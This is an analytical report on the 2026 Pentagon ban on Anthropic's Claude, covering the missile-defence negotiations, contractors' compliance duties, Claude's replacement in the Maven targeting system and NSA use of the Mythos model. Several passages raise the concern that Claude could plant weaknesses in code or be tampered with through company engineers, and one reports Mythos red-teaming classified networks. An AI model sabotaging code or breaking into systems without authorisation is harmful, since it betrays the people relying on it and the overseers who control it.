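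These orders followed Trump's February 27 post, which covered every federal agency. An agency spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing its contracts with Anthropic "as directed by President Trump". Salem (2026) published this statement in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* on March 6, three days before the Pentagon's leaders received Davies's memo.

The agency had been working with Anthropic on nuclear safety, and in August 2025 they joined to build a tool for detecting whether someone was using AI to learn about nuclear weapons for harmful purposes. Neither Salem nor Lin said whether the stop-work orders halted that project. If the orders did, the agency interrupted work on a nuclear danger to carry out a president's decision about another department's contract dispute.

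Lin later held that the Department of Energy had no lawful authority for its orders to stop using Anthropic's products, because Trump's directive was unconstitutional retaliation. Government lawyers had described the agencies' actions as "internal IT housekeeping", but Lin answered that one agency after another had said it was carrying out the president's order.

On February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power stations, also refused a request to authorise Claude. The commission has no role in nuclear weapons, so its refusal is not evidence of whether Claude was used in them.

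### The missile question

The most disputed exchange of the negotiations was about missile defence. Michael asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, heading for the United States. He asked whether, if Claude could help stop them, Anthropic would refuse because of its ban on autonomous weapons. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported the exchange and dated it to early December 2025.

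People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei had answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A defence official later gave The Washington Post a similar account, but in this version the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting took place in January. The official paraphrased Amodei as saying, "You could call us and we'd work it out." Michael's sworn declaration supports the earlier date, placing Anthropic's alleged demand for a call at the December 4 meeting, though the passage Lin quoted doesn't mention missiles.

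Anthropic called the story "patently false". A spokesman said every draft of its proposed contract would have let the Pentagon use Claude for "missile defense and similar uses". According to Albergotti, at the February 24 meeting with Hegseth, Amodei repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence. NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense* reported that changes Anthropic proposed in December would also have allowed wide use in cyber defence.

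Michael's interviews support part of Anthropic's account. In one, published by The Republic, he recalled Anthropic answering a question about a Chinese hypersonic missile with "OK, we'll give you an exception for that." He said the company also made an exception for a swarm of drones attacking American troops. But he told Pirate Wires that the missile exception came with a condition. In that version, the military had 90 seconds to act, and Anthropic said to "just call me every time something happens".

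Both sides agree that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence. They disagree about whether it offered permission in advance or wanted to be called each time. The drafts are the best evidence, and they favour Anthropic. Lin had the two men's emails exchanging contract language, and she found nothing in the record showing that Anthropic sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. That doesn't establish what Amodei said in person. He may have suggested a call before anyone had written the exception down, although that would be hard to reconcile with the company's flat denial.

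A call to Anthropic would have accomplished very little. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or change a deployed model, so a commander who used Claude without calling would at worst have broken a contract. If the model had refused to help, nobody at Anthropic could have changed its behaviour within 90 seconds. Radars and specialised software already track missiles and guide interceptors, and the published accounts do not explain what Claude would have done in such an attack.

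Michael made a better argument against exceptions in general in an interview also carried by Fine Day Radio. He said they don't work because he could not predict what the military would need next. A Pentagon official made the same point to Albergotti: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." An officer facing a new kind of attack may not have time to ask a lawyer whether it resembles one on the list.

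Anthropic's phrase "similar uses" would have helped, since it covered a class of defensive tasks. It would still have left disputes about which tasks qualified. Shooting down a drone is clearly similar to shooting down a missile, but bombing a crew about to launch another missile may not be. The Pentagon could avoid such questions by insisting on permission for any lawful use, though its officers would still have to decide what the law allowed.

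This is also the difference between a usage restriction and the "approval role" that Michael alleged in his memo. A restriction sets a limit before an operation begins, while an approval role would require someone at the company to make a decision during it. The Pentagon treated both as interference when it said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", as Fortune reported in March. Amodei replied that the two restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". His description fits the written terms better, but even a limit set in advance can prevent a commander from doing something lawful during a battle.

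### First to start, but perhaps last to finish

The systems that Davies wanted cleared first were also the likeliest to qualify for an exemption.

Her sequence for removal would contradict her exemption clause if "priority" meant that critical systems had the weakest claim to keep Claude. Only critical systems qualify for an exemption, so nobody could obtain one. "Priority" makes more sense as the order in which units should begin the work. Similarly, a hospital with a recalled model of ventilator would look for replacements for intensive care first, but it would keep patients on the old ventilators until the replacements arrived.

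Suppose one team uses Claude to summarise intelligence on foreign missile launches and another uses it to draft travel rules. The intelligence team should start looking for a replacement at once, and might spend months comparing the new model's summaries with Claude's. The travel team could start later, but would have to finish by the deadline even if the new model was worse. The intelligence team could ask for an exemption if its new model kept missing important details, so it might finish after the travel team despite starting earlier.

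This keeps Claude longest in some of the systems where a fault would do the most harm. That can be the safer choice, because removing a tool also has risks. Without summaries, an analyst with hundreds of reports to read might miss an important one. Anthropic had offered to keep its models available "for as long as required" during a handover, so the Pentagon did not have to accept a gap in service.

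The argument for waiting is much stronger for supporting software than for a command system. An analyst who doubts a summary can check it against the original report, and the unit's risk plan could require such checks. An operator with 90 seconds to stop a missile would not have time to check. If Claude was in any system of that kind, Davies would have had good reason to demand a quick replacement and to be very reluctant to grant an exemption.

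## What contractors had to do

Contractors supply much of the military's software. Davies's ban applied to any contractor that used an Anthropic product on work for a Pentagon contract, whether or not that work was critical.

That test is harder to apply than it sounds. Claude is an Anthropic product, but a program that Claude wrote might not be. A company can use Claude by selling it to the Army, building it into other products the Army buys, or letting engineers consult it while they work.

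In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April, four technology trade associations wrote that a contractor had to go beyond checking whether it had sold Claude to the Pentagon and ask, "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?"

### Four versions of the ban

The government described the ban on contractors in four different ways, and a company's duties depended on which one it followed.

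Hegseth's post on X contained the widest ban, barring military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, whatever the work. Government lawyers eventually conceded that no statute supported this, but contractors could not safely ignore it. Hegseth never withdrew the post, according to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. When Anthropic first asked Judge Lin to block it, a government lawyer would not agree to an order blocking it and said the Pentagon "will take action as needed". Lin noted that the Pentagon could also enforce the post quietly, by not hiring companies that ignored it. In another exchange with her, a government lawyer said the wider ban was "no longer in case", according to notes published by Lawfare.

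Davies's memo was narrower because it covered only work under Pentagon contracts. It applied to all such work, whether the contract was to run a warehouse or build a missile.

Section 4713 might reach just as far, depending on what counts as using a supplier. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic* opinion, Katsas wrote that an agency may bar "subcontracts that use the supplier to perform work for the agency". An engineer's ordinary Claude subscription does not look much like a subcontract. But government lawyers had told the court that the designation kept Anthropic's software from "being used in the performance of Department contracts", which would cover the engineer's subscription. TechNet read the law just as broadly, relying on a standard contract clause that applies to anything a company uses to perform the contract.

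Section 3252 was the narrowest, at least as government lawyers explained it to Lin in March. The law firm Wiley listed three concessions from their briefs and oral argument in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026):

- The designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor to one of the Pentagon's main contractors on a particular piece of work.
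- Contractors could use Claude on anything they did for other customers, including other federal agencies.
- A contractor could use Claude under a general licence, meaning the ordinary terms on which it sells to businesses, to write software for a national security system.

The last concession is surprising because Congress wrote section 3252 to protect exactly those systems. If the Pentagon feared that Claude might hide flaws in its work, it should also have worried about code that Claude wrote for a weapon. Programmers can read and test code before they install it, which partly answers this objection. The lawyers also said the Pentagon could still forbid this use of Claude, but would need a power other than its section 3252 designation.

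Defence purchasing rules give the concession some support. Under these rules, equipment that a contractor uses counts only if the contract requires it, or requires its use "to a significant extent". A contract for weapons software usually specifies what the software must do and lets the company choose its programming tools.

The concessions soon lost most of their practical value. Lin's injunction suspended the section 3252 designation from April 2, but contractors were still subject to the designation under the broader law. News reports that month could have led them to opposite conclusions. According to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, the administration had responded to the injunction with steps that cleared the way for contractors to keep using Claude. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that contractors could not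 use Claude in their work with the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. MeriTalk's account was the safer guide, because the steps PBS described presumably undid only the measures Lin had blocked.

### Notice, inventory and certification

Under Davies's procedure, contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors. Contractors then had to inventory and remove Anthropic's AI and, by the end of the 180 days, certify in writing that they had complied.

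Contractors' experience varied widely. TechNet said in April that the Pentagon was pressing the group's members to start complying "within days or weeks", because contracting officers could demand a statement under each contract. A company with forty contracts might have to make forty statements about the same software. Yet some Air Force Research Laboratory contractors may not have received a formal notice until July.

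According to the associations, the standard purchasing clauses required a company bidding for new Pentagon work to leave Anthropic's products out of its offer or ask for a waiver. Under an existing contract, the company had to tell the contracting officer how it would reduce the risk, wait for any contract change, and then alter its product. Davies's memo was stricter. TechNet quoted it as one that "prohibits waivers", leaving only the rare exemptions that she could grant to a military unit.

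It is unclear whether those clauses applied. They implement orders under the 2018 supply chain law, and Wiley noted in the spring that the government had issued no exclusion order against Anthropic under that law. Such an order normally requires consultation with an interagency council and 30 days' notice to the supplier. TechNet complained that the Pentagon was using its section 4713 finding to get the effect of a removal order without those steps. If so, contractors had the burden of a formal order but couldn't be sure they had its protections, such as the right to request a waiver.

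The research laboratory gave its contractors more specific instructions. They had to report by August 1, a month before the removal date, through a public online form hosted by Microsoft. Breaking Defense reported that the laboratory wanted to know about Anthropic products anywhere in a company's systems. This might include products that the company used only for civilian customers and was free to keep, so an accurate report could list many more products than the company had to remove.

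The notice also covered products from Anthropic's "affiliated offices or entities". Companies are usually affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. Amazon and Google each held a large minority stake in Anthropic, which probably did not make them affiliates. If it had, contractors would have had to report their use of Amazon's cloud and Google's email, which nobody seems to have suggested.

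Certifying was the riskiest step. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's resulting loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard for the truth but not honest mistakes. A contractor therefore needed to know how thoroughly to search before signing.

### Four hard cases

The table shows how each version of the ban would probably apply to a company with a Pentagon contract. Courts have not decided most of these cases, so some entries are interpretations of the ban's wording.

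| The company's use of Claude | Hegseth's post | The memo | Section 4713 | Section 3252, as government lawyers described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on work for civilian clients | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Under a general licence, to write code for a weapon | Banned | Banned | Banned on the government's reading | Allowed |
| Inside a subcontractor's product that sends queries to Claude | Banned | Banned | Probably banned | Allowed unless Anthropic is a formal subcontractor |
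| None, but its military software contains free code that Anthropic published | Unclear | Probably banned | Unclear | Probably allowed |

#### Civilian clients

A contractor could keep using Claude for civilian clients under every version except Hegseth's. It would have the same problem as the cloud company serving both hospitals and the Air Force, which is keeping civilian and military work separate.

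Small companies worried about much more remote connections. ACT | The App Association's *Brief of Amicus Curiae of the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT)* (2026), filed for small software developers, gave the example of a developer who uses Claude to write medical records software for a hospital system that also has a contract with the Department of Veterans Affairs. The worry was that the developer's use of Claude could put the hospitals in legal trouble.

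A developer that sold software to hospitals with a Veterans Affairs contract almost certainly did not have to remove Claude, because Veterans Affairs is a separate department from the Pentagon. Even Hegseth's post applied only to companies that did business with the military. But a developer without a lawyer might not have known this, and a nervous hospital could have demanded a different model anyway. ACT predicted that small firms would set up separate processes with different AI models for different customers, at considerable cost, so that they could promise some customers that Claude had not been used in their work.

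#### Code for a weapon

The disagreement between the versions matters most for an engineer who uses Claude to write weapons software. In March, government lawyers told Lin that section 3252 allowed this use. Davies's memo did not allow it, because the engineer was working on a Pentagon contract. With the section 3252 designation suspended and the section 4713 designation still in force, a cautious company would have told the engineer to stop using Claude.

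A contractor that stops using Claude still has the code Claude has already written. TechNet said that a company can't cleanly remove such code once it is built into a product, and often can't tell which lines Claude helped write. The associations asked whether the ban covered such code in products already on sale to commercial customers, and said they had found no clear answer.

The most natural reading of the memo is that contractors could keep code written with Claude. Davies ordered companies to remove Anthropic's products, and a company that stops using a word processor can keep the letters it wrote with it. The case for removing the code is that Claude might have planted a weakness in it. If that worried the Pentagon, it could have asked for a security review, which would usually be much cheaper than a rewrite.

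ACT described an even more minor use, in which an engineer pastes a faulty function into Claude, asks what is wrong with it and writes the fix herself. She has still used Claude on the contract, so under the memo she should not do it again, but her employer has nothing to remove because the finished product contains nothing that Claude wrote.

#### A subcontractor's product

The squadron's repair-planning software clearly violates the memo. A subcontractor's search box in the software sends each query to Claude, so Claude is doing part of the work that the Air Force is paying for.

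The government's account of section 3252 might not cover the search box, even though the search box sends the Air Force's own queries to Claude. A software company that buys access to Claude on ordinary terms does not obviously make Anthropic a formal subcontractor on the Air Force's contract. On the government's account, then, the search box and the engineer's coding tool could both be legal. The purchasing rules also cover technology bought for inclusion in a national security system, so the Pentagon could perhaps have defended a broader position than its lawyers did.

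The main contractor can usually learn by asking whether a subcontractor's software uses Claude. The subcontractor would know, because it has an account with Anthropic or a cloud company, pays for its queries, and has to write the instructions that tell the program when to call Claude. Each company can ask its own suppliers the same question, but one careless company in the chain can make the answer wrong.

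Asking suppliers works much less well when a supplier used Claude to build a product that does not itself call Claude. ACT's example was a parts supplier that manages its projects with an online tool. The tool's maker had recently rebuilt the interface using Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets Claude read files, write code and run commands on a programmer's computer. The supplier has no right to know how the toolmaker writes its software and could not tell from the tool itself. The associations' "touching, in any way" test, taken literally, would cover the tool, though it is hard to see what danger to the military removing it would prevent.

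#### Open-source code

Franklin Turner warned Alper about open-source code that came from Anthropic. A contractor has a fair chance of finding code that Anthropic itself published, because open-source packages normally come with the publisher's name and a licence. Programs that list a product's components can search for that name automatically. The search is less reliable when someone has copied a few hundred lines into another package without the name and licence.

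It is less certain whether a contractor has to remove such code. A company that downloads it for free has bought nothing from Anthropic, and its only contract with Anthropic is the licence, so "commercial activity" and "subcontract" are poor descriptions. "Products" fits better, so the memo probably covers the code. The security argument for removing it is weak, since anyone can inspect the code and Anthropic cannot change copies already downloaded.

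ACT was concerned instead about code that volunteers had written with Claude's help. It described a defence contractor's developer whose program relies on more than 800 open-source packages, and a hobbyist who had used Claude Code six months earlier to speed up part of a popular database library. Claude's code is plain text, like a person's, so the developer cannot tell which packages Claude helped to write, and the volunteers have no duty to say. A contractor that had to certify that it used no such code probably could not do so honestly, however much it spent.

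### The Huawei standard

The 2018 ban on Huawei equipment raised a similar problem, and the government dealt with it by limiting how far contractors had to search. Under the purchasing rules for that ban, a contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" before it states whether it uses the prohibited equipment. The contractor must look for information it already has about who made its equipment, but the rules expressly say that the inquiry need not include an internal or third-party audit.

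This standard would be manageable for the developer with 800 packages. The company would check its purchase records, software licences and the names of the packages' publishers, and ask its engineers what they used. It would have to act if it found Anthropic's name, but otherwise it could sign, even though a volunteer might have used Claude. The standard clause for orders under the 2018 supply chain law uses a similar test, which is another reason it mattered whether that clause applied.

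Nobody has reported a comparable limit in Davies's memo, which required certification of "full compliance". A contracting officer might have accepted a reasonable search, but a company could not count on that. It would have been wise to describe its search in the certificate instead of promising that no trace of Claude remained.

The Huawei ban was harsher in that it also covered contractors' civilian work. But a company could comply by replacing equipment throughout its offices, without working out which router served which customer. The ban on Anthropic exempted civilian work, so contractors had to separate it from their military work.

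Huawei equipment was also easier to recognise, because a router has a maker's label and a serial number, although another brand's device may contain Huawei parts. Contractors also had more time, since the part of the law that restricted their own use took effect two years after Congress passed it. ACT contrasted the Anthropic designation with the treatment of an unnamed equipment maker, evidently Huawei or its Chinese competitor ZTE. After Congress acted in 2018, regulators held several rounds of public consultation in 2020 and 2022, where companies could point out practical difficulties and learn what officials expected. In ACT's view, Hegseth had shown no sign of considering how contractors would remove Claude.

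An urgent threat can justify faster action, and consultation would have been a poor way to deal with a supplier that was about to sabotage a weapon. But the Pentagon could easily have defined "use" in the order, or explained what to do about code that Claude had already written.

### What the ban cost

No published total exists for what contractors spent or how many contracts they lost. The available figures come mostly from Anthropic and trade associations that supported it in court, and several are forecasts.

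In the first week of March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "losing big partnerships with defense contractors", but did not name the contractors or say how many there were. But the company said that more than a million consumers were signing up for Claude each day.

Before Lin issued her injunction on March 26, defence contractors that had built Claude into their government work were reviewing their reliance on it, and many were looking to end that reliance. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with the company, though this figure does not measure how many left. These facts come from the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and they are the best evidence because the government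 did not dispute them.

Lin said that a partner that paid Anthropic several million dollars a year had replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA is a civilian agency, so the ban on Pentagon work cannot explain the change. Trump's order to all federal agencies may explain it, or the partner may have been cautious.

Even the fate of Anthropic's own contracts is unclear. In April the D.C. Circuit wrote that the Pentagon had "canceled its contracts with Anthropic", in a passage that TechNet quoted. Government lawyers later argued in California that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The court and the lawyers may have been referring to different contracts.

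Anthropic's largest loss figures are predictions. It told Lin that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose "50–100 percent" of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. It also predicted that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Lin called this evidence unrebutted, meaning that the government offered no competing estimate.

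The forecast was also based on the widest version of the ban. To obey Hegseth's post, a contractor would have had to stop paying Anthropic altogether, but under Davies's memo alone it could have kept paying for Claude for its civilian work. A loss near 100 percent is therefore plausible only if contractors stopped paying entirely, either to obey the post or out of fear.

Government lawyers cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Her reasoning is good for Trump's and Hegseth's posts but weaker for the Pentagon's own ban, because the injunction did not cover the section 4713 designation and the removal continued throughout. The growth suggests that Anthropic could survive the loss of Pentagon work, at least before the deadline arrived, but it is weak evidence of how a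 boycott by every military contractor would have affected the company.

The trade associations reported "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" among contractors. Lin quoted this from a brief in her case, and the associations used the same words in their Washington brief. This is one account, from groups whose members sell to the government and use Claude, and it doesn't include the number of contracts or any company names. CCIA was one of the four associations behind the Washington brief, so its later criticism of the D.C. Circuit's ruling is not independent support.

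TechNet explained why replacing Claude was expensive. Some of its members used Claude to test whether their products met the government's security requirements, and others used it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Many had found no adequate substitute for Claude in some of these tasks. Removing it could therefore make a product less secure for a while, even though the order was meant to protect military systems. ACT added that small developers would never recover what they spent on the change, even if a court later overturned the ban.

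The associations estimated that some companies would need at least six months to develop and train equally secure replacements. Davies allowed 180 days, or about six months, so a company that started on the first day might barely have finished in time.

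## Replacing Claude on military networks

Contractors could buy a substitute for Claude on the open market, but Claude had no competitor on the Pentagon's classified networks when Davies signed her memo. The United States had been at war with Iran for six days by then. Officials had to get another model onto the classified networks before they could remove Claude without leaving a gap.

### What takes minutes and what takes months

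Swapping Claude for another model is the quick part of removing it. Claude's weights are files on a secure server that receives prompts from other programs. Once a second model is running there, an administrator can redirect the prompts to it within minutes and delete Claude's files later. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quoted a source close to Palantir who called this step "simple".

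The software built around the model takes longer to change. Programmers write a model's standing instructions partly by trial and error, and wording that works well for one model may work badly for another. Suppose a tool uses Claude to list every sighting of a missile launcher in two hundred intelligence reports, with a date, a place and a level of confidence, and a second program plots the sightings on a map. If the new model writes dates in a different order, or leaves out sightings it rates as doubtful, the map will be wrong. For each tool, someone has to run old reports through the new model, compare its list with Claude's and rewrite the instructions.

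Palantir designed its software to reduce this work. A layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform connects Maven to a language model, and Palantir's commercial customers can pick that model from a catalogue, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The choice on classified networks was far narrower, and Anthropic had supplied all of Maven's language models until then. Palantir says its software works with any model, but in March its chief executive, Alex Karp, was still saying the company would "probably" add models other than Anthropic's.

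Security approval can take months. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so the model has to run on approved computers inside the network, and reviewers have to check it and everything it connects to. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that changing software at the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". Michael gave the same explanation for the Pentagon's position in March, and CSIS quoted him as saying that he couldn't "just turn on a few other models".

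Users also have to adjust to the new model, and that can't be scheduled. People who work with a model for months learn which of its answers to double-check. If Claude tended to confuse two towns with similar names, an experienced analyst would check town names, but might miss a different error in the new model, such as dropping the last item from a long list. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, expected the risk to rise slightly early in the change. The heaviest users would be most exposed because they had built the most elaborate ways of working with Claude.

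### Claude in the Iran war

The United States began bombing Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth's post, and hit more than a thousand targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The News, relied on three people familiar with the system. Two of them said that Claude, paired with Maven, was in daily use across most of the military. Two also said that the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready.

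Maven does much more than a language model can. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS. Image-recognition programs find possible targets in satellite and drone footage and put yellow boxes around them. Another program uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could reach a target. The user can then order the strike from the same screen.

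A language model lets users question this system in ordinary English. It can also summarise documents, suggest what an enemy may be planning, and look for patterns in thousands of detections from the image programs. Palantir's documents describe other uses, including a library of rules that helps officers decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. The Post's sources said Maven, powered by Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Malwarebytes' *Pentagon ditches Anthropic AI over security risk and OpenAI takes over* (2026), a security company's summary of reports by The Wall Street Journal and Axios, listed Claude's uses as intelligence assessment, target analysis and modelling operations.

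Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) described a smaller role for Claude, as an add-on that helped Maven's other parts work together. Citing Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, it said that Claude did not recommend targets directly. Kahn similarly said that Claude was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. The source who described Claude's work to CBS News said its main task was sifting intelligence reports.

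These accounts may be compatible. The Post's sources were describing Claude and Maven together, and other parts of Maven could have produced a list of targets that Claude then explained or put in order. The senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) were also describing the whole platform when they said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. But even a summary that recommends nothing can influence a decision, because a busy officer is likely to look first at whatever is at the top. The people who know exactly what Claude did have spoken only anonymously, and the named experts were describing it from outside.

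Replacing the model would not correct outdated intelligence. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, which fenced it off at some point between 2013 and 2016. Military intelligence had apparently missed the change. Any language model that summarised the old record would have repeated the mistake.

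### Dependent on Claude, or on having a model?

The best measurement of Maven's value comes from exercises the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quoted, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Palantir and Anthropic didn't announce their partnership until November 2024, so the corps almost certainly achieved this without Claude.

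An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of an earlier tenfold gain from image recognition. If this single anonymous estimate is roughly right, switching off Claude in March without a replacement would have slowed targeting to about a fifth of its speed.

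That would be a serious loss in a war, and it explains why the Pentagon kept Claude running. But the gain came from having a capable language model, and the military depended on Claude mainly because it had no other. Michael more or less conceded this in September. According to Vincent, he told reporters that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic, because the model might have fallen behind its competitors.

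Michael's argument supports adding models more clearly than it supports removing one. He also said that the leading developer changes every month, perhaps every week. Buying from several developers leaves the military less exposed to such changes, but if Anthropic takes the lead again, the Pentagon won't be able to use the best model available.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon became more committed to Maven. On March 9, the day its leaders received Davies's memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. Replacing Palantir would be much harder than replacing Claude, because Palantir's software contains the data connections, the map and the controls.

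### The changeover

In mid-March, Cameron Stanley said that the move off Claude in the Iran operations would take more than a month to begin. He said work to install a different model was already under way, and Bloomberg Government quoted him as saying that the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs". At the time, his office was about to take over Maven from the intelligence agency that had been running it.

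On March 20 Colonel Arlon Smith, who runs the Marine Corps programme Project Dynamis, said that the Marines would not be using Claude in Maven. He referred to the department's recent guidance, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. It is unclear whether the Marines had been using Claude before, but Smith apparently thought they could manage without it while Central Command was using it in a war.

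Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by early June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems. Michael said in September that Maven had switched "months ago". If the tests included Maven, its users probably changed over in early summer, three or four months after the removal memo. That timing fits Kahn's warning about slow approvals, although it was fast by Pentagon standards.

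Michael said that about 90% of classified work had already moved, but he did not explain what he was counting. If a few popular tools account for most use, 90% of prompts could have moved while half of the tools still relied on Claude. The last tenth may also have been the hardest to move, because units tend to start with whatever is easiest.

On October 5, BBC News reported that the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the BBC's sources said Claude had still been in Maven a week earlier. That would be within the Pentagon's final deadline of September 29, or very close to it. Their account conflicts with Michael's statement that all the Maven work had moved months before.

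Both could be true if the two sides meant different things. Maven's users may have switched to new models in the summer while a copy of Claude stayed installed, either as a backup or because one neglected tool still called it. Maven also runs at many headquarters, and one may have switched later than the others. Davies's order required removing even an unused copy, but a commander mainly needs to know which model people are relying on. If the BBC's sources meant that analysts were still using Claude every day, Michael was wrong.

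*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean summary of the BBC report, put the end of use about two months later than planned and attributed the delay to Claude being built into many systems. The explanation is plausible, but the figure is too high. The original target in that account was the end of August, about five weeks before October 5. Measured against the deadline in the April memo, the Pentagon was less than a week late, if it was late at all.

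### The claim that nothing was lost

On October 11, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models and that the change had no effect on operations. He said the military was now using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download. The people who build each application choose the model for it (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

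Sankar is well placed to know, since his company runs the software, but he also has a strong interest in the answer. In the same interview he said that the ability to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so it would have been bad publicity if the change had gone badly. The Pentagon has also asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, also pointed out that Sankar was speaking as a contractor to the American military.

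Sankar said a few weeks later that Palantir still works with Anthropic and that he did not regret it, according to *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). He therefore had some reason not to belittle a partner's product, although saying that a customer can easily replace a product mildly belittles it.

"No operational impact" is also a loose standard. It could mean only that the military cancelled no missions, even if analysts worked more slowly or made more mistakes for several weeks. The errors that worried Kahn would be especially hard to notice, because users looking for Claude's faults would miss the new model's.

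No independent measurement of the change seems to be public. A useful one would compare how long analysts took to process similar batches of reports before and after the switch, and how many mistakes a second analyst found in each batch. The Pentagon could have collected these figures while testing the new models, but it has not published any. The numbers that officials and executives give cover AI as a whole. Sankar said that planning a thousand strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that reduces 4,000 hours of work to four. Even if this is accurate, it doesn't show how much of the time saved depends on the language model, or whether it matters which model is used.

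Still, Michael and Sankar are probably right that the military found adequate substitutes. Nobody has reported a failed operation or a unit that had to go back to Claude, and the replacements came from some of the strongest AI developers. But the evidence is too limited to rule out a temporary loss of quality.

### Mythos

While the military was removing Claude, other officials were trying to get a newer Anthropic model. Mythos Preview, announced in April, was so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic gave it to only about 40 organisations. By mid-April the White House was discussing its use inside the government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). On April 17 Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Both sides called the meeting productive, and the planned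 next steps involved departments other than the Pentagon.

Lin's injunction had blocked the president's ban while the case continued, so civilian agencies could restore access to Anthropic's products but did not have to. There seems to be no public account of how many did. In June, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies were clamouring for new AI tools while the White House gave them no guidance. A Commerce Department centre that evaluates AI was reportedly testing Mythos in April, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian government networks, did not have it, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026).

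The National Security Agency had Anthropic's Mythos model despite being part of the Pentagon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19 that two sources said the agency was using Mythos, and one said its use was spreading in the wider department. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to its story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). Later reports supported the main claim. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the agency was using the model for cyberattacks and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

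The agency also used Mythos on the government's own networks. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the agency's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that Mythos had been used to red-team the military's internal networks, which means attacking them with authorisation to find their weaknesses.

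After the designation, the National Security Agency adopted a new Anthropic model and used it to look for security holes in sensitive systems, information that would be useful to a saboteur. By June it had reportedly also let in the company's engineers, although Michael had told the D.C. Circuit in April that such engineers were one way for Anthropic to interfere with its models. The agency's decisions are better evidence of how dangerous the Pentagon thought Anthropic was than the continued use of Claude in Iran, which the needs of the war could excuse.

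The agency's best defence is that red-teaming is supervised, and that perhaps no other model could do the job as well. Officials can reasonably accept a risk in one place and refuse it in another. But they have to weigh each use separately to do that, and Hegseth had defended a complete ban by saying that this would be too slow and expensive. The agency's leaders may also never have shared his opinion of Anthropic. There is no public sign that he ordered them to stop.

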